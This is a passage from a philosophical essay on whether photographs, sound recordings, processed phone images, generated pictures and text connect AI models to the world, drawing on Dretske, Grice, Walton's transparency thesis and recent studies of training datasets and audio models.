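Premise 4 is plausible too, but it doesn't quite lead to the conclusion. Dretske describes a device that helps new drivers change gear. Its speedometer distinguishes 100 speeds, which is about 6.6 bits of information, and sets off one of four tones. The tone for 25 to 49 miles an hour carries only 2 bits, and the device classes 32 and 43 miles an hour as the same kind of speed because it discards the difference between them. Similarly, a sharp-eyed child may get more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted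 teacher does, yet not recognise it as a daffodil, because she hasn't learned which differences to ignore. A model that receives a million photographs of dogs has plenty of information about dogs, but it may not have a state that is about them. The same photographs also carry information about lenses and lighting, so something other than the information must determine which of these a state is about and when it is mistaken.

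A learner also doesn't take up all the information it receives. Once a rat has learned to expect a shock after a noise, experimenters can add a light that always comes with the noise. A shock is then more likely when the light is on, but the rat doesn't learn to expect one from the light alone, because the noise already predicts it.

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, has a more basic objection to adding images or video without much change to how a model learns. He thinks language is grounded in public standards for using it correctly, which speakers accept but can dispute. Someone who calls a fox a dog has broken such a standard, which a photograph of the fox doesn't contain. Photographs may still give a model some content about dogs, but his view challenges the assumption that this content is what the word "dog" means.

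### Sentences as natural signs

Premise 2 is the weakest. The three rings on Grice's bus mean by convention that the bus is full, but the fact that the conductor rang three times is also evidence of a full bus. The shopkeeper's entry likewise carries two bits of natural information about rain. Millikan argues more generally in *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs* that a true statement made in the normal way, without lying or confusion, is itself a local natural sign of what it describes. Isaac (2018) treats natural and conventional meaning as two kinds within one broader category.

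A sentence is also a natural sign of its speaker. In Dretske's example, Herman says he won't come to a party. His words mean only that he won't come, but his saying them may also carry the information that he speaks English and dislikes the host. A large collection of writing therefore carries a great deal of natural information about the people who wrote it and, through their beliefs, about where they lived.

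A defender of pictures can reply that this information gets into text by very different routes. One person writes "It rained" because she got wet, another because he heard drops on the roof, and another because a friend told her. Millikan acknowledges this variety. In each case, the writer believed it had rained and used the same convention to express that belief. So the sentence reflects only what somebody noticed about the rain, thought worth mentioning and had words for. A photograph of a square, by contrast, can show the pigeons there even if nobody counted them.

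This reply is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than 5. Photographs carry natural information that people seldom write down, though text could carry it too. Someone could type out the value of every pixel, and the text would carry everything in the image file. Natural signs, like conventional ones, can require a reader to know the local rules. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so the reader has to work out which language the writer was using. An animal that finds bird tracks has a similar problem if quail and pheasants leave the same tracks.

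### Three mixed cases

A weather station adds a line to a text file every minute, giving the time and a temperature such as "14.2". The numerals are arbitrary and engineers chose the Celsius scale, but the log, like the camera frame, depends on the world independently of anyone's beliefs. If the sensor is in direct sun, an entry may be false as a statement of the air temperature but still carry natural information about how hot the sensor was. The log is less detailed than the frame, because each entry gives one temperature, while the frame shows a whole square.

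A staged photograph is harder to classify. Suppose an advertising photographer photographs a stuffed spaniel in front of a fire. The picture carries natural information about the stuffed animal's shape and coat. By Dretske's standard, it can't carry the information that a live dog was there, since none was. For Scarantino and Piccinini, it may carry the information that there was *probably* a live dog, if most pictures like it show live ones. That probability falls as the share of staged pictures in an archive rises.

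Whether the staged photograph has non-natural meaning depends on whether the photographer hides the staging. Grice imagines a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder to mislead a detective. The handkerchief has no non-natural meaning, because the man doesn't intend the detective to recognise his intention. A photographer who passes off the stuffed spaniel as a family pet is doing much the same. But if he expects viewers to see that he has arranged the scene to suggest a cosy home, the photograph has non-natural meaning much as a drawing would.

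In Britain, a red triangle with a leaping deer on it warns drivers about wild animals. A photograph of the sign carries natural information about the triangle and the rust on its post, but the warning is conventional, and a model that learns from the photograph would still have to learn that convention. The photograph is also weak evidence of deer nearby, because highway authorities tend to put these signs where deer cross. That information depends on what someone at the authority believed about deer, just as the diary's information about rain depends on what the shopkeeper believed.

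## Whether photographs put viewers in contact with their objects

A photograph of a dog carries information about the dog regardless of what anyone believes. The philosopher Kendall Walton thought this gave viewers an unusually close connection with the things in photographs. In *Transparent pictures*, Walton (1984) argued that photographs are *transparent*, meaning that we see things through them. On his view, a woman who looks at an old snapshot of her dead great-grandfather sees him. If that is right, one might hope that a model trained on photographs gets some of the same connection.

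Walton meant the claim literally, and Cohen and Meskin quote his warning against treating it as a colourful exaggeration. In his view, the woman sees the old man by seeing the piece of paper, much as she might see someone by looking at a mirror. Walton wasn't saying that she feels as if the old man were in the room, or that the snapshot is a substitute for him.

He relied largely on a challenge that Pepp, in *On Pictorially Mediated Mind-Object Relations*, describes as a slippery slope. Nearly everyone agrees that we see things through windows, spectacles and mirrors, so it seems arbitrary to deny that a guard sees a burglar on a closed-circuit monitor. If the guard does, it is hard to say why someone looking at a live broadcast, a recording or a still photograph doesn't also see what it shows. To resist this conclusion, a critic has to find a requirement for seeing that mirrors meet and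 photographs don't.

### Three conditions

Walton also wanted to limit what counts as seeing one thing through another, but his limit included photographs and excluded paintings. He gave three conditions that he thought were necessary for this kind of seeing.

The first condition is that the picture depends on the scene. If the great-grandfather had smiled, the snapshot would have shown a smile. A careful portrait can meet this condition too, but not every handmade picture does. Abell, in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, mentions artists who draw mountains by formula and may draw much the same peak whichever mountain is in front of them.

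The second condition is *belief-independent dependence*, which means that the picture would have differed had the scene differed, whatever its maker believed about the scene. Walton imagined an explorer who comes back from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. If they are sketches, we have to rely on his belief that he saw a dinosaur, because without that belief he wouldn't have drawn one. A camera would have recorded the animal whatever he thought it was. His beliefs affect where he points the camera, but not how it records the animal's shape.

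Walton's third condition is that people's mistakes follow real similarities between things. He imagined a machine that takes in light and prints a description of the scene in words. The printout depends on the scene and not on anyone's beliefs, but he thought it obvious that people who read it don't see the scene. He explained the difference between reading and seeing by the mistakes people tend to make. In his examples, quoted in the blog post *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*, someone reading a description may confuse a house with a horse or a hearse, because the words are alike. Someone looking at a house, or at a photograph of one, is more likely to confuse it with a barn.

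The second condition has attracted the most criticism, partly because many drawings seem to meet it. An artist can let her eyes guide her hand without forming beliefs about what she is drawing. Abell supports this with an experiment on an illusion in which a disc looks larger when small discs surround it than when large ones do. When people reached for the disc, the gap between finger and thumb matched its real size, which suggests that accurate visual information guided their hands even though their conscious experience was distorted. Later experiments have cast doubt on this result. In a historical example of such drawing, Galileo copied the patches of light and dark he saw on the moon through his telescope, and learned from his drawings that its surface was pitted.

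Walton accepted that tracings and absent-minded doodles are probably transparent, so his second condition doesn't separate all photographs from all handmade pictures. It still separates the explorer's photographs from his sketches.

### A carnation in the mirrors

Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll rejected the slippery-slope argument that we see things through photographs. They argued that seeing something requires knowing where it is. When you see a cup on the table, you know roughly where it is in relation to you, but a snapshot of a cup usually gives you no idea where the cup is.

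In 1997 Walton answered with two cases. In one, you see a carnation through a long series of mirrors, but you don't know how many there are or how they are angled. In the other, the carnation is right in front of you, but you suspect there are mirrors around, so you don't trust its apparent position. You don't know where the carnation is in either case, but Walton thought you see it in both.

Currie was willing to say that you don't see the carnation through the long series of mirrors. Cohen and Meskin would rather drop the knowledge requirement. They point out that doubt can destroy your belief about where the carnation is without affecting your eyes. Animals and newborn babies may also see things without having any beliefs. On their view, you see something only if the process that produces your visual experience carries information, in roughly Dretske's sense, about where that thing is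 relative to you. A mirror meets this condition, because the image changes when the carnation moves. A photograph of your grandmother doesn't, because the picture stays the same when you carry it across town, even though she is now in a different direction from you. An earlier, shorter paper by Cohen and Meskin, *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, uses the same idea but requires a reliable source of information about location.

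Moon (2018) replies in *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent* that a mirror image can stay the same too. Suppose a carnation is 2 metres behind you and a mirror is 8 metres in front of you. The carnation's reflection appears 10 metres behind the mirror, so it looks 18 metres away. Now the mirror moves away at 1 metre a second and you follow it at 2 metres a second. After three seconds you are 8 metres from the carnation, but its reflection still looks 18 metres away. Moon concludes that a mirror shows only where the reflection is. People can work out where the object is because they usually know where the mirror is, and they could do the same with a photograph if they knew where the camera had been.

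Cohen and Meskin could answer that they judge a process by what it typically does, so one odd case doesn't matter. But they have more trouble with live video. They say it fails their condition because someone could buy a longer cable and move the monitor twenty feet without changing the picture. A telescope raises the same problem, because adding mirrors could move its eyepiece without changing the view. They reply that this would make it a different telescope, and that each of the two telescopes carries information about location. But one could equally call the monitor on its longer cable a different viewing system. Their condition gives a plausible reason to exclude snapshots, but it isn't clear that it excludes the guard's monitor.

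### Mechanical contact

Another objection is that a mechanical connection to a thing isn't enough for seeing it. According to Martin, Walton held that to perceive things is to be in contact with them in a certain way, and that a mechanical connection like that of photography counts as contact. Martin gave examples in which the connection is mechanical but nobody sees the cause. We don't see an earthquake by looking at a seismograph trace, an animal by looking at its footprints, or a person by looking at a photograph so badly focused that it shows only a grey blur.

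In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton (1986) replied that he had never thought a mechanical connection was enough. Every theory of perception has to explain why we see some causes of our experiences and not others. When you look at a vase, for example, the lamp and your optic nerve also help cause your experience, but the vase is what you see. He argued that several of Martin's examples would be a problem for photographs only if they were a problem for perception in general. The third condition may also exclude the seismograph, because a passing lorry can leave a trace like that of a small earthquake, though the lorry and the earthquake look nothing alike.

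In *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021), Vivian Mizrahi defends Walton by describing the connection in more detail. She builds on the work of the psychologist Fritz Heider and argues that photography is a visual medium like air, water, glass or a mirror, which can transmit the visible properties of distant objects to a perceiver. She extends this to digital cameras on the grounds that individual pixels correspond to properties of the light rays that the lens selects. The comparison works better for the wells of a sensor than for the finished file, in which software has estimated two thirds of the colour values. Photographs also differ from a pane of glass in that they can go on showing a dog for years after it has run off.

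Some of this disagreement is about the word "see". Walton said he would settle for a new notion, being "in contact with" things, which would cover mirror images, photographs, fossils and footprints but not drawings. Part of his evidence was how photographs make people feel. Goya's etchings of war are horrifying, but Timothy O'Sullivan's photograph of dead soldiers in the American Civil War is disturbing in another way, because these particular men lay there. Pepp separates this feeling from actual contact. Louis Daguerre's picture of a Paris boulevard, from about 1839, shows a man having his shoes shined, and viewers may feel they are looking at two real people. If the picture turned out to be a painting of an imaginary street, they would have had the feeling without being in contact with anyone.

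Pepp also sees no good reason to make contact depend on the absence of beliefs. If people can see with elaborate visual aids, some of those aids might use information from other people's beliefs and still be reliable. She tentatively concludes that seeing a tree through a window, in a photograph and in a painting are not importantly different in kind. On this view, paintings as well as photographs would be able to put people in contact with things.

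### Seeing in real time

Moon proposes two other conditions for seeing in the ordinary sense. One is that it happens in real time. Suppose a father looks through a powerful telescope at a giant mirror twelve light-hours away. He would see his son as he played in the garden the day before. Moon thinks this is a kind of seeing, but not the normal kind. If everything we saw reached us an hour late, we would be practically blind.

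Starlight is a difficulty because it may take thousands of years to arrive. Moon answers that in everyday talk a star is a twinkling point of light in the sky, and the twinkling happens now. This answer is less convincing in the case of an astronomer who watches a star explode and believes she is seeing something that happened long ago.

Moon's other condition is that the image must be "empty", meaning that nothing is really there where the object appears to be. A mirror image is empty, but a wax figure that automatically copied the son's every movement in real time would not be. Moon expects most people to deny that the father sees his son by looking at the wax figure. A photograph is a solid object, but the scene viewers see in it has depth, and there is nothing at that depth behind the paper. Moon concludes that a live photographic image can be transparent, so the guard can see the burglar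 on the monitor. But the woman with the snapshot doesn't see her great-grandfather in the normal sense, so this defence of transparency gives up Walton's best-known example.

| | Depends on the scene | Independent of beliefs | Mistakes follow real similarities | Carries information about location relative to the viewer | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | yes | yes | yes | yes (Moon disagrees) | yes |
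| Live video | yes | yes | yes | no, according to Cohen and Meskin | yes |
| Snapshot | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Careful painting | yes | usually not, according to Walton | yes | no | no |
| Machine's printed description | yes | yes | no | no | possible |

### Photographs as the work of people

All sides of the dispute so far assume that a camera produces a picture more or less by itself. *What's So New about the “New” Theory of Photography?* (Costello, 2017) calls this the orthodox view. Its roots include the French critic André Bazin's idea that photographs form automatically, without human creativity. In the early 1980s Roger Scruton and Walton developed it in different directions. Scruton concluded that an ideal photograph can't be representational art, because it is related to its object only causally and so can't express a thought about that object. Walton's version allows for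 photographic art.

The newer theory begins with what photographers do. In 1997, Patrick Maynard described photography as a family of technologies for marking surfaces with light. Dawn Wilson later pointed out that no photograph exists at the moment of exposure. Light forms a changing image on the film or sensor. A "photographic event" records information from this image, and people or software must then process the record before there is anything to look at. Different software could turn the same digital record into sound.

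Wilson argued that Scruton had confused the light image with the photograph. If someone blacks out a room facing the Eiffel Tower and leaves a pinhole, the image on the far wall depends only on the scene at that moment, so it gets darker when clouds arrive. A photograph of the tower taken on a sunny day stays sunny, and how it looks also depends on how somebody developed or edited it.

Dominic Lopes defines a photograph as an image made by a process that includes a photographic event and some steps for producing images. On his account, those steps can depend on someone's beliefs, so a photographer who combines several negatives because she thinks the sky looked dull is still doing photography.

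Costello sees two difficulties for the newer theory. First, if a photographer edits a picture of the Eiffel Tower until it looks like the Taj Mahal, it isn't clear what the result is a photograph of. Second, the theory has to explain why people trust photographs as evidence. Lopes answers that certain institutions make photographs trustworthy. The Associated Press adopted a rule against altering photographs in 1989, and in 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed a photographer who had combined two pictures from the Iraq war. Such rules would be unnecessary if the photographic process prevented changes.

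Many photographs depend on scenes regardless of what their makers believe. The newer theory is compatible with this. It implies only that being a photograph doesn't guarantee such dependence. Someone who wants to know whether the pictures in an archive depend on scenes in this way therefore has to find out how people made them.

### The value of photographs as evidence

A photograph can be good evidence about a dog even if nobody sees the dog through it. Most sources of information about how things look also carry information about where they are. To see a carnation in a mirror, for example, you have to be in the right place, and the image depends on where the carnation is relative to you. Cohen and Meskin call photographs "spatially agnostic informants" because they carry information about the visible properties of things but not about their location relative to the viewer. They think this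 is part of what makes photographs valuable, since people often want to know what something looks like when they are nowhere near it.

An accurate portrait also carries this kind of information wherever it hangs. Cohen and Meskin explain the difference in trust by what viewers believe. People recognise a photograph as a photograph, and they expect photographs to be informative. They usually recognise an accurate portrait only as a portrait, and they know portraits may flatter. Bird-watchers trust the illustrations in a field guide much as they trust photographs, because they expect such illustrations to be informative too.

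Abell objects that this leaves out real differences between pictures. People know that courtroom drawings are usually informative, but newspapers would print photographs instead if courts allowed them. Similarly, a colour negative carries information about a car's colour, but a lawyer would show the jury the print because the colour is much easier to tell from it.

Her own account has two parts. A way of making pictures is *reliable* to the extent that things would have to be very different for it to produce a misleading picture. A portrait painter could easily have decided to leave out a scar, but an ordinary camera would miss it only if the camera were faulty or the conditions unusual. A picture is *rich* to the extent that it shows many features of its object. A picture of a woman is rich about her hair if moving a single hair would have changed the hair in the picture, but not if she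 would have had to be bald for it to look any different. Artists add details one at a time, and the scene may change while they work, but most cameras record the whole scene at once.

People need reliability and richness in different proportions. A crude picture is enough to show whether a galloping horse ever has all four hooves off the ground, as long as it is reliable. A detective at a crime scene wants a picture that is rich as well as reliable, because she doesn't yet know which detail will matter.

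Neither quality protects viewers from mistaking what a picture is of. Abell distinguishes what a photograph shows from the thing that caused it. If someone had filmed the moon landing in a Hollywood studio, the pictures would show astronauts on the moon, but they would be excellent evidence only about the studio. In a milder case, the boulevard in Daguerre's photograph looks almost deserted because the exposure took several minutes and the passing carriages moved too quickly to leave a trace.

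### An archive with no viewer

Transparency is a claim about viewers. In his reply to Martin, Walton wrote that perceiving something is partly a matter of having perceptual experiences that it causes. Software can process photographs without anyone looking at them, and his argument gives no reason to think that a model has visual experiences while it trains on them. So even if people see dogs through photographs, it doesn't follow that a model does.

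Walton's first two conditions, however, don't require a viewer. A snapshot in a locked drawer would still have been different if the dog had been different. When the photographer Garry Winogrand died, he left 2,500 rolls of undeveloped film, which already held a record of the people he had photographed. Cohen and Meskin add that a camera can record a scene that nobody sees. For instance, an automatic camera in a forest may photograph a fox that no one noticed. Somebody could draw that fox accurately only after seeing it or a photograph of it.

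The dependence also survives copying, much as information does on Dretske's xerox principle. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus, 2023) gives the example of an early portrait of Abraham Lincoln. Someone photographed the original plate, a magazine printed the photograph as a pattern of dots, and someone later scanned the page. If Lincoln's nose had been longer, it would probably be longer in the scan.

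The other conditions matter less here. Photographs may not carry information about where an object is relative to the viewer, but a model in a data centre has no use for the dog's location relative to itself. The delay between the photograph and the training run rules out seeing in Moon's sense and separates an archive from live input, but it doesn't remove information about the dog's coat.

Abell's account applies only partly to AI models. Richness matters for a model as it does for a detective, but the difference between a negative and a print matters much less. If a developer replaced every brightness value in the archive with 255 minus that value, people would find the pictures hard to read, but a model trained on them from the start could learn just as much. The same would be true if the pixels were shuffled in the same way within every patch. Abell suggests that prints are easier for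 people because they engage our ability to recognise things by sight, which a model doesn't have before training.

The point about reliability is harder to apply to AI models. A juror who knows she is looking at a photograph gives it more weight than she would give a drawing. An archive from the internet may contain press photographs, advertisements and paintings of dogs, often without labels to distinguish them. A model could learn to tell many of them apart by appearance, but it might still mistake a photorealistic painting for a photograph.

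Contact with particular objects also doesn't fully explain what a word means. Each photograph of a dog comes from one particular dog, but the word "dog" applies to all dogs, including those that nobody has photographed. Causal links to a million particular dogs don't by themselves explain how a model's word covers other dogs, or why it doesn't cover foxes.

### Testing models by their mistakes

Walton's third condition concerns the mistakes viewers are apt to make, but it can still be useful to ask whether models confuse things that look alike, such as a house and a barn, or things whose names are alike, such as a house and a hearse.

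Walton's describing machine now exists, because many vision-language models can caption photographs. If such a model calls a house a barn, its mistake follows a visible similarity, whereas writing "hearse" would seem to follow the similar spelling. Either way, someone who reads only the caption is in the same position as the reader of Walton's printout.

Magnus applied the test to programs that generate pictures from written requests. He first argued that a generated picture of Lincoln might meet the first two conditions. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs in the training archive would show it, and so would the generated picture, whatever the user believed. But when Magnus misspelt the name as "Ehbruham Lynkon", he got a man who didn't look much like Lincoln. *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx* reports that a request for "Karl Marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment,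 a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses. A request for an orange colour scheme could produce fruit. Magnus concluded that generated pictures fail the third condition, because they are open to verbal mistakes as well as visual ones.

This is thin evidence about models in general, since it comes from a few requests to generators from 2022 and 2023. Also, the mistakes arose when the program processed the words. A newer program that corrected the spelling first would avoid them, but its pictures of Lincoln would be no more closely connected with him than the older program's were.

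Programs that start from a picture give a more direct test, and their mistakes don't all fit Walton's two kinds. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, and an image classifier then labelled a school bus an ostrich. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin, and a widely used classifier labelled it an elephant. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. These systems are old, and newer ones may well resist the same tricks.

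The elephant mistake is based on a real similarity, but one that people largely ignore when they can see the animal's shape. The iPod mistake is based on a word, even though CLIP received that word as part of a photograph. The ostrich mistake has no basis in spelling or in any likeness that people can see. So training a model on pictures doesn't ensure that it will confuse the same things that people confuse when they look at them.

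Walton used the third condition to separate pictures from descriptions for human readers, but it separates them much less well for models trained only on text. Human readers may confuse "house" with "hearse" because the words share most of their letters. A language model usually receives common words like these as separate tokens, whose numbers don't reflect the spelling. Texts about houses also resemble texts about barns more than texts about hearses. The model's embedding of "house" is therefore likely to be closer to that of "barn" than to that of "hearse", and many of its mistakes will follow similarities between the things themselves.

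## Sound recordings, processed photographs and generated images

An ordinary snapshot of a dog would have looked different if the dog had looked different, whatever the photographer believed. But training data also includes podcasts, phone pictures that software has partly redrawn, cartoons, and computer-generated images. Only some of these depend on the world in the way a snapshot does.

### Hearing through recordings

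Sound recordings have this kind of dependence at least as clearly as photographs. Steenhagen, in *Sounds as perceptual mediators*, argues that they also let us hear things that are no longer there. When the pianist Keith Jarrett improvised in Cologne in January 1975, his audience heard the piano by hearing its sound. Someone who plays the album today hears a very similar sound, and it is similar because of how the original sounded. Steenhagen concludes that she hears the piano too. She wouldn't if a device stimulated her brain so that she merely seemed to hear it. Similarly, after a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, investigators played back the cockpit recording to find out what the rudder and the crew had been doing, and it would be odd to say that they heard only their loudspeakers.

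Steenhagen contrasts the album with a star that exploded more than 10,000 years ago. People could see the explosion in 2013 because its light was still arriving. Jarrett's piano is no longer audible in that way, but the recording makes it audible again without needing a piano. Steenhagen therefore thinks the recording represents the piano to the listener rather than making it present.

As with photographs, the causal link between a recording and its source doesn't require anyone to perceive it. The link can also hold for only some features of a recording. Many electronic pianos play back recordings of single notes from a real instrument, so the sound of each note depends on that instrument, while the tune depends on the player. Similarly, the sound of a cloned voice depends on a real person, but someone else may have typed the words.

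### A recording and its transcript

Suppose a podcaster says "Lovely dog" about an animal that has just bitten him. A transcript preserves only the two words, while the recording also preserves his tone of voice, the pause before he spoke, the echo of his kitchen and perhaps a growl. Each second of sound takes up 6,000 bits at the EnCodec setting described earlier. A second of ordinary speech contains two or three words, which might take 60 bits as text tokens, so the recording is about a hundred times larger. Much of the extra data is room noise, but some of it, such as his tone, helps show what he meant.

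Yadavalli and Pimentel (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much, using speech from television and podcasts. They measured the mutual information between a feature of the meaning, M, and a channel, C, such as text or audio:

I(M; C) = H(M) − H(M | C).

H(M) is a listener's uncertainty about the feature before she reads or hears the sentence, and H(M | C) is her uncertainty afterward. Audio carried more than ten times as much information about sarcasm and emotion as text did. It added less about whether a sentence was a question, presumably because the wording often shows that already.

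A tenfold difference in bits can reflect a much smaller difference in accuracy. Suppose half of a comedian's remarks are sarcastic, so a listener starts with one bit of uncertainty about each. If she can identify the sarcastic ones with 60 per cent accuracy from a transcript and 90 per cent from the audio, the transcript gives her about 0.03 bits per remark and the audio about 0.53, or eighteen times as much. The comparison also covered only single sentences, and a reader who knew about the bite might recognise the sarcasm from the transcript.

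Compared with a transcript, a recording of speech mostly adds information about the speaker and the room. It captures the podcaster's voice and the growl in the background whatever he believes, but what he says about the animal still depends on his beliefs, as it would in a diary. An archive of audiobooks therefore connects a model closely to the narrators' voices, but hardly more closely than text does to the things they read about. An archive of barking and rainfall does connect it more closely than text to dogs and rain.

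How much a speech model can learn about voices and echoes depends on whether it is trained on recordings or transcripts. Google's AudioLM (2022) learned from recordings of speech without transcripts. Given three seconds of speech from a speaker who was not in its training data, it could continue in the same voice with similar background sound. A model trained on transcripts of the same recordings could continue the sentence, but it could learn about voices and echoes only from written descriptions of them.

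Many commercial models fall in between, because their developers take a finished text model and train it further on speech paired with text. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such models use the sound. In one condition, actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with various emotions, and the models had to name the emotion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 34.9 per cent of the time from audio alone, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni dropped from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent when it also received the transcript. On laughs and sighs, no model scored above 23 per cent, though always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 32.6. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a recording can contain information that a model makes little use of.

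### Phone photographs

A phone's software does much more to a picture than estimate missing colours and compress the file. Suppose someone uses a recent phone to photograph an egret, a white wading bird, on a distant shore.

The phone starts by taking a burst of pictures and merging them. According to Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, the small movements of the user's hand help the phone gather more detail than a single shot could. Each movement shifts the image slightly on the sensor. A spot on the egret that fell on a red-filtered well in one frame may fall on a green-filtered well in the next, so the software has fewer colours to estimate. Merging also reduces random noise, which falls with the square root of the number of frames, so nine merged frames have about a third of the noise of one. All of this detail still comes from light that the egret reflected,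 though over a short period rather than at one instant.

Next, the software sharpens the picture. Developers can train sharpening software to predict a sharp picture from an artificially blurred copy. If the merged frames show a soft edge along the egret's neck, the software draws a crisp one. The edge's position depends on this egret, but its crispness depends partly on how edges looked in the training pictures.

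The last step is zoom, and at 100x the phone uses only a four-hundredth of the area its 5x telephoto camera captures. On a sensor with 48 million wells, that leaves 120,000, so a finished picture of 12 million pixels would have a hundred pixels for every well. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, updated in March 2026, explains that a generative model keeps the few shapes and colours that are there and fills in the missing information. On the later Pixel 11 Pro, this happens above 30x and up to 120x, and Google describes the result as having "new, detail-rich pixels".

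Suppose the egret's eye is too small for the sensor to record. The software may still draw a yellow eye, because most egrets in its training pictures had one. If this egret had lost an eye, the sensor data might have been the same, and the software would have had no reason to draw anything different. The yellow eye may well be correct, but this bird's eye didn't cause the software to draw it.

Information theory gives a general form of this point. Let S be the scene, D the sensor data and O the finished picture. The software receives only D, besides what it learned beforehand and perhaps some random numbers, so

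I(S; O) ≤ I(S; D).

Processing can't add information about the particular scene photographed. If the sensor data fit several versions of a detail equally well and the software supplies one anyway, that detail no longer depends on the scene. Sharpening may produce such details in very fine textures, and generative zoom routinely does.

The errors are easiest to see when the subject has a definite structure. Android Authority published a 100x picture of a passenger jet, taken with the Pixel 10 Pro, in which the wings were far too thin and one engine wasn't attached. PhoneArena described a user's picture in which the text was unrelated to the text in the original. Google told reviewers that it doesn't apply this model to people, for whom a plausible but invented face would be a much more serious mistake.

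The Pixel 10 can also analyse up to 150 frames when someone takes a group photograph, according to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*. If no single frame has everyone looking right, it blends several. Each smile in the picture may have happened, but the people may not have all smiled at the same moment. Someone who used the photograph as evidence that two people were smiling at each other could be wrong, even if neither face was redrawn.

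### Generated pictures and composite portraits

An image generator starts from a written request, without sensor data about a present scene. Its pictures can still depend on real things through the photographs it was trained on, as Magnus argued. When he asked a generator for Lincoln in a funny hat, it put a sort of pom-pom on Lincoln's head. The face, including the nose, depended on what Lincoln looked like, but the pom-pom didn't depend on anything he wore. Magnus compared this with cutting a hat out of one photograph and pasting it onto another, where both parts depend on something real but their combination doesn't.

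He also considered whether human beliefs affect the picture in some other way. The programmers had beliefs about algorithms and data, but these had no more to do with Lincoln's face than his own beliefs did. But a user who generates many pictures and keeps the one closest to his idea of Lincoln makes the result depend on his beliefs. Paintings in the training archive have a similar effect. Magnus replied that someone could train a generator on photographs alone, and that it would still be odd to treat its pictures as ordinary photographs.

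His example of Karl Marx helps to explain why. Midjourney failed on "Karl Marks" but reliably produced a good likeness when he spelled the name correctly. The generator connects a name to a face through the words that people attached to photographs. If most people had labelled photographs of Friedrich Engels "Karl Marx", a request for Marx would probably produce Engels. A real photograph of Marx would still show Marx even if it were mislabelled. So even when a generated face depends on real photographs, whose face it is may depend on whom people believed the photographs showed.

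Composite portraits are a useful comparison. Francis Galton made them in the nineteenth century by exposing one photographic plate to several people's pictures in turn. Smarthistory's *Improving humankind* discusses one that combined pictures of 23 Royal Engineers. If each picture received an equal share of the exposure, each man contributed about 4 per cent of the result. A scar on one man's cheek would hardly show, but a square jaw shared by most of them would. Galton used such portraits to promote his eugenic ideas, relying on photography's reputation for objectivity, although the results also reflected his choice of sitters.

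A generated picture of "a dog in a park" likewise depends on many dogs rather than any particular one. But Galton gave each sitter a fixed share of the composite, and he could have listed the sitters. A generator's training mixes the influence of millions of pictures, and how much each one matters varies with the request. A composite is also usually blurred where the sitters differed, so viewers can tell that it shows no one in particular. A generated picture is sharp, and the dog in it has definite markings, as if it were an individual.

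So the picture may be good evidence of what dogs generally look like. But if someone requests a picture of a dog in a certain park at noon, the result doesn't make it any more likely that a dog was there. If the picture later enters another training archive, the only information about dogs it can add is what the generator had already learned and what people contributed through their requests and their choice of which pictures to keep. It also passes on the generator's mistakes.

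### What image archives contain

The mix of picture types in an archive depends on who built it and how. ImageNet, which researchers used for years to train image classifiers, is mostly photographs. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Archives gathered automatically from the web are much more mixed.

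For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues examined the roughly 200 million images left in LAION-400M, a 2021 collection of captioned web images, after near-duplicates were removed. They labelled a sample by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They called an image natural if it had detailed textures and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches and paintings.

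| Collection and method | Natural | Ambiguous | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 19,000 images labelled by hand | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| LAION, classifiers at ordinary settings | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| LAION, classifiers at strict settings | at least 28% | 64% | at least 8% |
| ImageNet, classifiers at ordinary settings | 89% | 10% | 1% |

Even the 61 per cent estimate doesn't measure how many images are photographs. High-quality computer renders count as natural, though a designer may have invented everything in them, and some real photographs count as renditions because blurring has destroyed their texture. Images that are mostly text count as ambiguous, so there is no separate figure for screenshots.

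More recently, developers have published some details about the datasets they use to train image generators. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) puts about 55 per cent of its billions of images in a category called "Nature", but this includes almost anything that isn't a person or a design. The developers were wary of images from other AI models, but they deliberately added pictures of text produced by ordinary software. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists photographs, illustrations, design material and mock-ups of app screens, but doesn't give the share of each. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes about 1.3 billion image–text pairs, which also deliberately include design and synthetic images.

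There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of images on the web that are AI-generated. When Pew Research Center estimated how many web pages AI had written, it analysed only the text. Results from studies of single platforms vary widely. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found AI imagery in about 25 per cent of top TikTok search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, but in only 4.9 per cent of those on Instagram. More than 80 per cent of the AI imagery looked photorealistic. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimated that 12 per cent of the images in posts on X about a US election were AI-generated, and that a tenth of the users who shared such images accounted for 80 per cent of them. Neither study used a random sample of the web, and developers filter what they collect, so these percentages can't be applied to a training archive.

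An image therefore may or may not have a link to the depicted scene that is independent of anyone's beliefs, and the link may cover only some of its features. In the 100x photograph, the egret's outline depends on the bird on the shore, but its eye depends on other egrets. Some text, such as the weather station's log, also has this kind of link.

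## Whether text is as causally connected to the world as images

When a woman writes "A dog bit the postman", the dog has affected her sentence only through her eyes, memory and beliefs. A photograph of the bite would be linked to the dog more directly, which seems to refute the claim about origin. But one can also defend that claim by arguing that ordinary sentences are connected to things closely enough for their words to be about them.

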